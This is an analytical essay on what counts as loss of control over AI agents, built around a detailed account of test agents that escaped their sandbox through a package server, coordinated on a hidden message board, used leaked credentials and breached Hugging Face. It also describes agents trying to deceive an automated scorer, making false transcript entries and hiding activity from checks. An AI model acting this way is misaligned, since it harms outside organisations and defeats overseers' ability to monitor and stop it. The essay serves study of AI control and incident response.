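# When an AI experiment becomes a loss of control

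## What it means to control an AI agent and to test one

AI companies increasingly build their models into agents, which work towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. These tools act on real computer systems, so an agent's mistakes can affect those systems, and some agents have gone beyond the limits that their operators set. Researchers and regulators call the serious cases "loss of control", but they don't agree on which cases count. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. This is partly because people mean different things by "control".

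### How an agent works

A chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's output goes to software, which acts on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a modest example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Suppose an employee asks for a drink that the machine does not stock. The work might go roughly like this:

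1. A program around the model passes it the standing instructions, the employee's message and a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model writes out some reasoning (its "chain of thought") and ends with a request for a tool, say a web search for suppliers.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model writes an order and the program sends it. The company has now spent money.
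5. When the drinks arrive, the model sets a price, makes a note of it and goes on to the next message.

The middle steps can repeat many times, and nobody need approve any of them.

Claude did parts of the job well. It identified a demand for speciality drinks, found products and adjusted the stock to employees' tastes. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once proposed to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved considerably, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned because the failures ran through the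 whole period of operation, so no single bad output explains them.

One remedy is to keep a human in the loop, with a person reviewing and approving each action before it takes effect. This requires much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on which more than 100 experts advised, even makes the lack of supervision part of its definition of an agent, which pursues goals "with little to no human oversight".

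### Training, evaluation, internal use and deployment

The safeguards around an agent depend on why somebody is running it. In training, a model first learns patterns from large amounts of data. Developers then adjust it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Models that will become agents also practise tasks with tools, so they may take actions during training as well as produce text. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely in this later stage, so an unfinished model may not refuse them. The developer therefore has to rely on protections outside the model: network restrictions, records of each run, and a sandbox, which is a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems.

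An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. The sandbox and monitoring should stay in place during the test. Testers more often remove the safeguards in or near the model, such as its refusals and the filters that block dangerous requests.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models in research, development and operations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguards as monitors that flag harmful behaviour, sandboxes, and restrictions on what each agent may do. Outsiders know little about how well these work, since most independent evaluators have tested models only through external interfaces. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

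Public deployment, in which customers use the model for real work, should have the fullest protections. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), which compares safeguards in testing and in production, describes controls that stay fully active, check permissions, block unauthorised actions and refer more serious cases to people. This is more an account of good practice than a finding about what companies do. In May 2026, American and Australian cyber-security agencies also advised organisations to build in controls from the start and to begin with lower-risk tasks for agents, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

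Testers often want to know the most a model can do, which is why a careful developer might switch off some of its safeguards. A model's refusal to attack a computer network doesn't show whether it could. If the developer mistakes the refusal for inability, it may release the model with protections that are too weak, and someone else may later find a way around the refusal. Some outside evaluators have worked with "helpful-only" variants, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. Even tests of these variants may underestimate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

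The argument for relaxing safeguards seems sound, but it means that a capability test may remove some of an agent's restraints just when its developer knows least about what the agent can do. Lu points out that a new round of training can produce abilities that nobody anticipated, and existing controls may not be adequate for them.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to "exercise oversight over an AI system and adjust ..." when the system acts in unwanted ways. The 2026 edition defines it more loosely, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, and gives adjusting and halting as examples. Under the looser definition, a person could have some control over an agent without being able to see what it was doing. The 2025 definition is more useful here because it makes oversight part of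 control.

In practice, adjusting an agent's behaviour requires enforceable limits. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, meaning the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, meaning its authorisation to take particular actions. The owner of a vending machine might give the agent a payment card and permit it to spend $50 a week. If the card has no spending cap, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions and works only if the agent follows them.

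The overseer must also be able to see what the agent is doing, which requires records that the agent cannot alter and a person or another system to read them in time. A capable agent may recognise that it is being watched and behave differently, so Lu recommends monitors that collect records through a one-way channel and never send their findings back to the agent.

Halting an AI agent can be harder than halting an ordinary program, because the agent may have delegated work to other agents, scheduled tasks for later or launched programs that run without it. A program might even be set to act when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that halting the agent would trigger it. Lu proposes a protected register of everything the agent has begun, which a shutdown controller can use to cancel tasks and revoke access. Any task set to start when the agent stops has to be disabled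 first.

The definition does not mention undoing an agent's actions, which an overseer will often need to do. Once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information out, shutting it down restores control of the agent but may not reverse the effects. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. None of the ten headings is about reversing what an agent has done.

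Control in this sense differs from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, and that sufficient safety measures might control even an unaligned one. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, argues that a model can match people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal. The two claims are compatible, because good behaviour in ordinary use, which is most of what a developer can observe, falls well short of perfect alignment.

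### Four types of control

Control may also mean different things depending on how much interpretation a person leaves to the machine. Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four types of control in *On Controllability of AI*, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
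- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no command and stops at a gym, because the system's assessment is that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy writes chiefly about a superintelligence able to improve itself. He concludes that no arrangement offers both safety and control, because a machine that takes orders literally will carry out foolish or malicious ones, and a machine with delegated control leaves people in charge of nothing. His list of types of control is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion. Explicit control is little use for an agent with a job to do, because the model must interpret an instruction such as "stock what employees want" before it can act on it. Most useful agents therefore work under the two middle types, and for Uuk and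 colleagues, loss of control occurs when either fails. But when an agent must interpret its instructions, the wording alone will not always show whether it disobeyed them. Firmer evidence has to come from limits that somebody set separately and in advance.

### What makes a test controlled

Safety engineers work with limits of that kind. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take from the study of industrial accidents a model in which a controller keeps a system within its safety constraints. If the system comes to operate outside them, control has been lost. A controlled test, in this ordinary sense, has a bounded environment, limits known beforehand, monitoring and a way to stop. (Whether the people whom a test might affect have agreed to it is a separate, ethical condition.)

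These requirements are harder to meet for agents than for conventional software. A conventional program that fails a test stays the same until a developer changes it. An agent can make a new plan within the same run, try another tool, write a new one or delegate part of the work. Testers usually specify the result and leave the method open, which puts the agent under pressure to find any route that succeeds. A simulated environment is safe only as long as the agent finds no way out, and Lu observes that another service or the real internet may become useful to the agent if the intended route is blocked.

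Lu therefore proposes two boundaries, one inside the other. The agent works in an inner sandbox, where testers may relax some controls. An outer boundary surrounds the sandbox, works independently and stays at full strength. The space between them holds monitors and perhaps a simulated outside system. If the agent crosses the inner boundary, testers may let the experiment continue to see what it does next. They must stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary, if it reaches a limit set for the test, or if they lose adequate monitoring. An escape from a sandbox can therefore be part of a controlled test if the testers planned for it and another boundary still contains the agent.

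Testers can check some safety properties without being as capable as the agent. For example, a rule that blocks connections to the public internet works without any understanding of the agent's plan, and a separate verifier can confirm from the network records that the rule blocked a trial connection. Lu concedes that not every safety property is so easy to check.

Agreed practice for controlling and testing AI agents is limited. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) advises testers to state the configuration, the agent's tools and privileges, its possible outgoing connections and a measured or justified bound on escape. It also reports that the field lacked an evaluated protocol for testing highly capable models with modified safeguards, covering containment, oversight, audit and stopping conditions. Developers were already running such tests when the paper identified this gap in July 2026.

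### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, for instance by disabling a monitor or concealing what it has done. The term need not imply that the system has a mind or a motive, since Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, by observable outputs and their effects. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system. They may trust it too much, or its decisions may be too numerous, fast or opaque to follow. The owner of the vending machine who stops reading the records after a profitable month has moved slightly toward passive loss of control, though the agent did nothing to cause this.

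*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a simple model of how control depends on the choices of both an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the proposed action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded forced intervention to represent work in which it would cost too much or be infeasible. Correction therefore fails if the agent never asks or the person always trusts.

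They also prove that, under certain conditions on both players' incentives, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the person worse off by doing so. In an experiment, two language models playing agent and overseer learned to defer and to check at risky points, which reduced safety violations. A designer has to build these conditions into the system, and an ordinary workplace may well not meet them.

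The active and passive categories don't settle every case. An agent that misreads its task may exceed its limits without working against oversight, while the people in charge are still trying to supervise it. Some would call that a failed experiment and others a loss of control. When does such an experiment become a loss of control, and has that already happened? These questions became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library and platform for AI researchers. The agents were taking a test that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described as a measure of maximum cyber capability.

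## The test that reached Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a short string of data (a "flag") as proof. Three times before the intrusion, people at OpenAI saw signs that agents were exceeding their limits, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to the end of July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Times below are in UTC.

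### The safeguards around the test

Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, but it could use Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted on its own network to supply agents with software packages. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could fetch those packages, and it could also store files. OpenAI meant agents on separate tasks to work in isolation, but they all had access to Artifactory, and many used the same login. Lu's scheme of two boundaries requires the outer one to hold when something inside it fails. Here, an agent that misused Artifactory could also use its internet connection.

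The agents in the attack ran on two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The other was a research model of comparable scale that OpenAI never intended to release, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model and about 5% to Sol, and understands that neither model was a "helpful-only" variant.

OpenAI ran both without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products, because the test was meant to measure their full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial coding agent to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a public summary of the findings, adds that the company's chain-of-thought monitors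 did not run on these tests, although they already covered many training runs and most internal coding. The lack of monitors is harder to justify than the lack of filters, because software that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't have to lower its score.

### Notes between agents, May and June

OpenAI traces the first stray file that agents wrote to Artifactory during training to 20 April. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file behind. On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file and wrote a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents wrote to it with the login OpenAI had given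 them, so the board required no break-in.

By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly. They used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI's agents were therefore already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to it.

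Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. This was people's first chance to stop the activity. OpenAI doesn't report what the team did next. It says only that the leaders who handled a related incident in July didn't know about the board. Training continued, and some of it rewarded agents for finding unintended routes.

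### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory and created accounts that would outlast their runs. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

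This seems to me the clearest of the three missed chances, if only because the responders had identified the test, the improvised communication and the misuse of the service. They may not have known about the administrator accounts, which OpenAI reports finding only on 5 July. Ending that run alone would not have prevented the intrusion, which came from runs that OpenAI launched ten days later. But it would have cut short the agents' control of Artifactory, and a decision to halt a test might have alerted people with authority over the next one to the message board.

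Instead the agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and made it unavailable. This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. They also brought a rebuilt copy online, which erased the messages as a side effect, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

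The third chance came with the decision to resume the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Some of their colleagues had known about the board since 27 June at the latest. The repairs addressed the vulnerable service that the outage appeared to reveal, but not the research model, which had been in training in the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available. The resumed tests gave that model another set of very hard tasks and another copy of Artifactory.

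### From the internet to Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July

The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, some agents reached the public internet again, and later that day they found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. The board they used most began that evening, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. METR counts 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the board within three hours of that first message.

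On 9 July agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application ran CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, and gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents then combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing systems to gain steadily wider access.

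The first confidential data came back from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Soon after 16:00, agents were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one small part of one system to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected computers). METR examined 533 agents that were already using the board and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

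OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time between 8 and 13 July, but nobody there knew about the attack. The company estimates that the chain-of-thought monitors it uses now, but had not deployed then, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own system, but the estimate is plausible because the agents described their plans so openly.

The attack weakened before anyone intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents went on to copy source code and collect more credentials. Hugging Face's own staff, who did not yet know whose agents these were, shut them out on 13 July and contacted Modal to close the agents' base there.

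### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. By then, Hugging Face had closed the routes the attacker used, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing its credentials and informed law enforcement. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system ran the whole campaign, but it could not identify the model. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material, a restriction the attacking agents had not faced. The staff then switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on their own computers.

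OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July while its agents were still active, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

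The connection came to light on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, which it had already done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. On the same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyber-attack.

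OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Its first post (OpenAI, 2026) described a test in a "highly isolated environment" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", but did not mention the messages in May, the alert of 27 June or the outage. The headline of Fatimah's (2026) news report, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, uses a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Other AI executives pressed OpenAI to explain how it had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised a technical report on 24 July but did not say when it would be published.

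By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it, four weeks after the on-call staff had judged that the run could continue. On 29 July staff found another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down too.

In its August summary, OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, but it does not call this one a loss of control.

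### Scale and harm

Hugging Face later published its own forensic timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which contains two of the figures below.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board, 8–13 July | about 1,200 | METR |
| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 | METR |
| Agents that took part in the attack | about 700 | METR |
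| Attack actions recovered from logs, 9–13 July | about 17,600 | Hugging Face, in Schneier |
| Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private Hugging Face code repositories copied | 4 | OpenAI |
| Customer datasets accessed | 5 | Hugging Face, in Schneier |

The logs cover about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this point, and cautions against reading the five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion. Those datasets are the customer content that Hugging Face identified, and their names and files suggest they were connected to the tests the agents were taking. The agents also obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code storage and the company's internal messaging,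 along with dozens of keys to other firms' services. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into production.

Agents also copied some private data into public datasets so that other agents could collect it, and in one case encrypted a private archive before posting it in pieces. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on, and the only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. The damage was fairly narrow for an attacker with administrator-level access, probably more because of what the agents were looking for than because of any limit on what they could have reached.

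Several other organisations had some involvement:

- Modal's customer lost control of its CyberGym application. Modal says that its own platform remained secure.
- A user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" had an account whose credentials were already public. The agents used it from 9 to 13 July to store data and attack tools.
- OpenAI's July update counts four accounts on four outside services in connection with the incident, two of which the agents only read. It also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests.
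- JFrog made the software through which the agents escaped. OpenAI reported the flaws to it, and says that JFrog's separate cloud product was not involved.

OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. Its research network fared worse, and it had to rebuild the compromised cluster.

### What the investigators could and could not see

OpenAI's technical report is the company's account of its own failure. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and Hugging Face's logs support its account of the intrusion. There is much less evidence against which to check its account of decisions inside OpenAI. The only source on why employees let the runs continue is a few sentences from the company. The report does not give the on-call staff's reasons on 27 June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing.

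METR and Redwood did not examine those decisions. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material they read dates from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the events of May, the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster, the safeguards, the company's response, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

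The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, each with the agent's chain of thought. To check coverage, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity there, though many transcripts had small gaps. This is good evidence about what happened on the board, and much better than they would have had after the first visit alone.

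The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away and said was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they could read what the agents had done but could not repeat the test under changed conditions to find out what caused the behavior. Because a single transcript could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Once, it described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies from Sol but says it might have missed them.

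OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it marks redactions. METR took no fee, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admits that in some editorial judgements it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, and I see no sign that it softened the main ones, several of which are unflattering to OpenAI.

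The two reports conflict on whether the agents corrupted the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries that agents made while testing ways to mislead the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The statements may refer to different records, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR found no large-scale falsification, but acknowledges that it might have missed a sufficiently good forgery.

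### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In its first explanation, posted on 21 July, OpenAI said that models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. Hugging Face reached the same view from its own logs, and OpenAI's technical report still presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. Many of their tasks could not be solved that way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked,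 so that they could fool the scorer.

METR had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. I would not put much weight on the exact split, since the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and an agent could want the same records for either purpose. The order of events is more persuasive, because the agents had a way to produce the flags by 9 July and still broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Wanting to steal the answers doesn't by itself explain why they went on.

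OpenAI comes close to accepting this in its public summary. It says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many continued because they expected a further check. It still names the search for solutions as a primary driver. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were wrong about the check. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face.

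The disagreement affects how serious the incident looks. Hundreds of agents looking for a general way to deceive a scorer are working against one of the ways people check what agents do, which is closer to active loss of control than one agent cheating on a task by copying an answer. However, METR found that when the agents tried to conceal what they were doing, they were almost always hiding it from automated checks and very rarely from human overseers.

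## The view that control is lost when an agent exceeds its authorised limits

On the strictest view, an operator loses control of an agent as soon as the agent produces an effect that the operator did not approve, whatever the agent's goal and however small the harm. OpenAI had not approved the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, so on this view it lost control.

### An effect outside the authorised scope

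*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, defines loss of control by three conditions: the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something an observer can check, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that only considers an unauthorised action, or says it will take one, does not meet the definition.

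To apply the definition, they built simulated workplaces and wrote a program that used only changes in the simulation to determine whether an agent had exceeded its authority. They then gave another language model the full record of each run and the list of what the agent was allowed to do, but hid the program's result. In a set of 250 runs covering ten kinds of work, the model and the program agreed every time. This suggests that people could apply the definition consistently if they had a complete list of authorised actions, as the researchers did, but few real operators have one.

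Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses a similar idea to describe how an agent's run can end. The agent may complete the task by approved means, or stop safely by reporting that the task is infeasible or referring it to a person. The run can also end when the agent produces an effect outside the approved set, which Bouke calls a scope escape. Any action aimed outside that set is an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent".

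### Why draw the line so early

One reason to leave intent out is that investigators often can't establish it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times, with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions in ten of those runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the whole situation was fictional. It could still count the actions, because they left accounts, messages and proposed code behind. (AISI calls them "unsanctioned", not a loss of control.)

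Drawing the line early also lets people act while problems are still easy to correct. OpenAI's agents already met the criterion in May, when they used other people's Hugging Face credentials, and stopping them then would have meant interrupting some training runs. By late July, two companies were rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in its research publications, and that it had seen agents use the internet in unintended ways before July. A rule based on effects would have classed those early signs as incidents that somebody had to deal with at the time.

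*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industrial operators already record near-misses as well as accidents, and use both to find root causes.

### 80,000 Hours and Casey Newton

The best-known advocates of the view that control has already failed argue less formally. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers addressing global problems, subtitles its page on the incident "we are losing control of AI agents". Its *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the attack as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs "so badly" that they did something that would be a serious felony for a human. This wording is consistent with earlier, milder losses of control.

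80,000 Hours argues that the damage was limited partly because of the target the agents chose. A similar group of agents might have attacked a bank, a hospital or a government agency, and developers have already trained far more capable systems. 80,000 Hours therefore treats the incident as a warning of something worse, and thinks that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Under the strict criterion, the incident is evidence that later agents will also exceed their limits, but not that people will be unable to recover. 80,000 Hours has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the incident fitted a view it already held.

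The journalist Casey Newton was blunter. "OpenAI lost control of its models", he wrote in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his newsletter Platformer a few days after the company's disclosure. He was replying to readers who had dismissed the attack. Some called it a marketing stunt, and he answered that law enforcement was involved and that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for several days. Others said the models had merely acted out hacker stories from their training data, but Newton thought that would be a reason to worry more.

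The most serious objection was that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the people who wrote the prompt. Newton partly agrees, since attributing values to models can absolve the people who build them. But he argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour even though the models "are not fully under the control of their makers". Who deserves the blame is a separate question from whether control failed. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

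Newton originally believed that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. He corrected this after METR's investigation, in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. His verdict did not depend on the motive, and he strengthened it, writing that AI capabilities have "already advanced beyond our ability to understand and control them". The incident doesn't establish that much. OpenAI failed to control the agents, but it might have succeeded with the monitoring it left out of these tests.

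### A line crossed many times

Under the strict criterion, operators have almost certainly lost control of agents already. OpenAI, which operated the models in question, says that they "communicated through unauthorized channels" and gained access to other organisations' systems.

Bouke examined 22 publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and found an effect outside the approved scope in 20 of them. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. Bouke was looking for cases of this kind, so the proportion does not measure how often agents exceed their limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gathers 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond a well-meaning user's instructions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers traced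 further unauthorised activity to agents that OpenAI seems to have built.

The earliest real-world effect on Bouke's list is the deletion of a company's live database in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. If control was lost when the database was deleted, the strict criterion can't explain why so many people saw July 2026 as a turning point.

### Three test cases

Suppose a firm asks an agent to delete one employee's old test files, with two limits. The agent must leave everyone else's files alone, and it may connect only to the firm's own software server.

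In the first case, the agent misreads a name and deletes a colleague's spreadsheet, which the firm restores from a backup within five minutes. This is a loss of control under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, and a scope escape in Bouke's terms. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious version in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of important passwords and keys. Three deleted the passwords and keys along with the rubbish.

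On this view, even an honest mistake can be a loss of control. That may seem harsh, but excusing mistakes would also excuse some serious events. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a test by the security company Irregular, which had told the models that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. A model then broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, but the mistake did not make the break-in any less harmful to the site's owner.

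On this view, whether the firm lost control depends on how it worded the agent's limits. If it had told the agent to delete whatever looked old in a shared folder, deleting the colleague's spreadsheet would have been within the authorised scope. The agent would have shown poor judgement, but the firm would not have lost control, even though the colleague would have lost the same file.

In the second case, the agent tries to connect to a forbidden address and the firewall blocks it. Ying and colleagues would not count this, because nothing outside changed. By contrast, *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking its stated limits, counts any call that crosses the boundary, even if it returns an error. It doesn't count reasoning that leads to no action. *ScopeBench* tests whether the agent respects its limits,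 whereas *The Missing Boundary* is about whether anything got past them.

It seems better not to count blocked attempts as losses of control, because the firewall did what the firm installed it to do. Counting them would also produce a huge number of cases. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict security policy, and about a third of trials (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action. The share was much higher on tasks that the policy made impossible, so many of these blocks may reflect a poor match between the task and the rules.

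The firm should still record the attempt. In Bouke's model, the chance of an escape at any step is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose one agent makes such an attempt at one step in ten, and a firewall blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. A second agent makes an attempt at one step in a thousand, with no firewall to block it. Both escape about once in a thousand steps, but if the firewall fails, the first agent will escape a hundred times as often as the second. A record of successful escapes alone would not show this difference. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations, and only 23 of them even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones.

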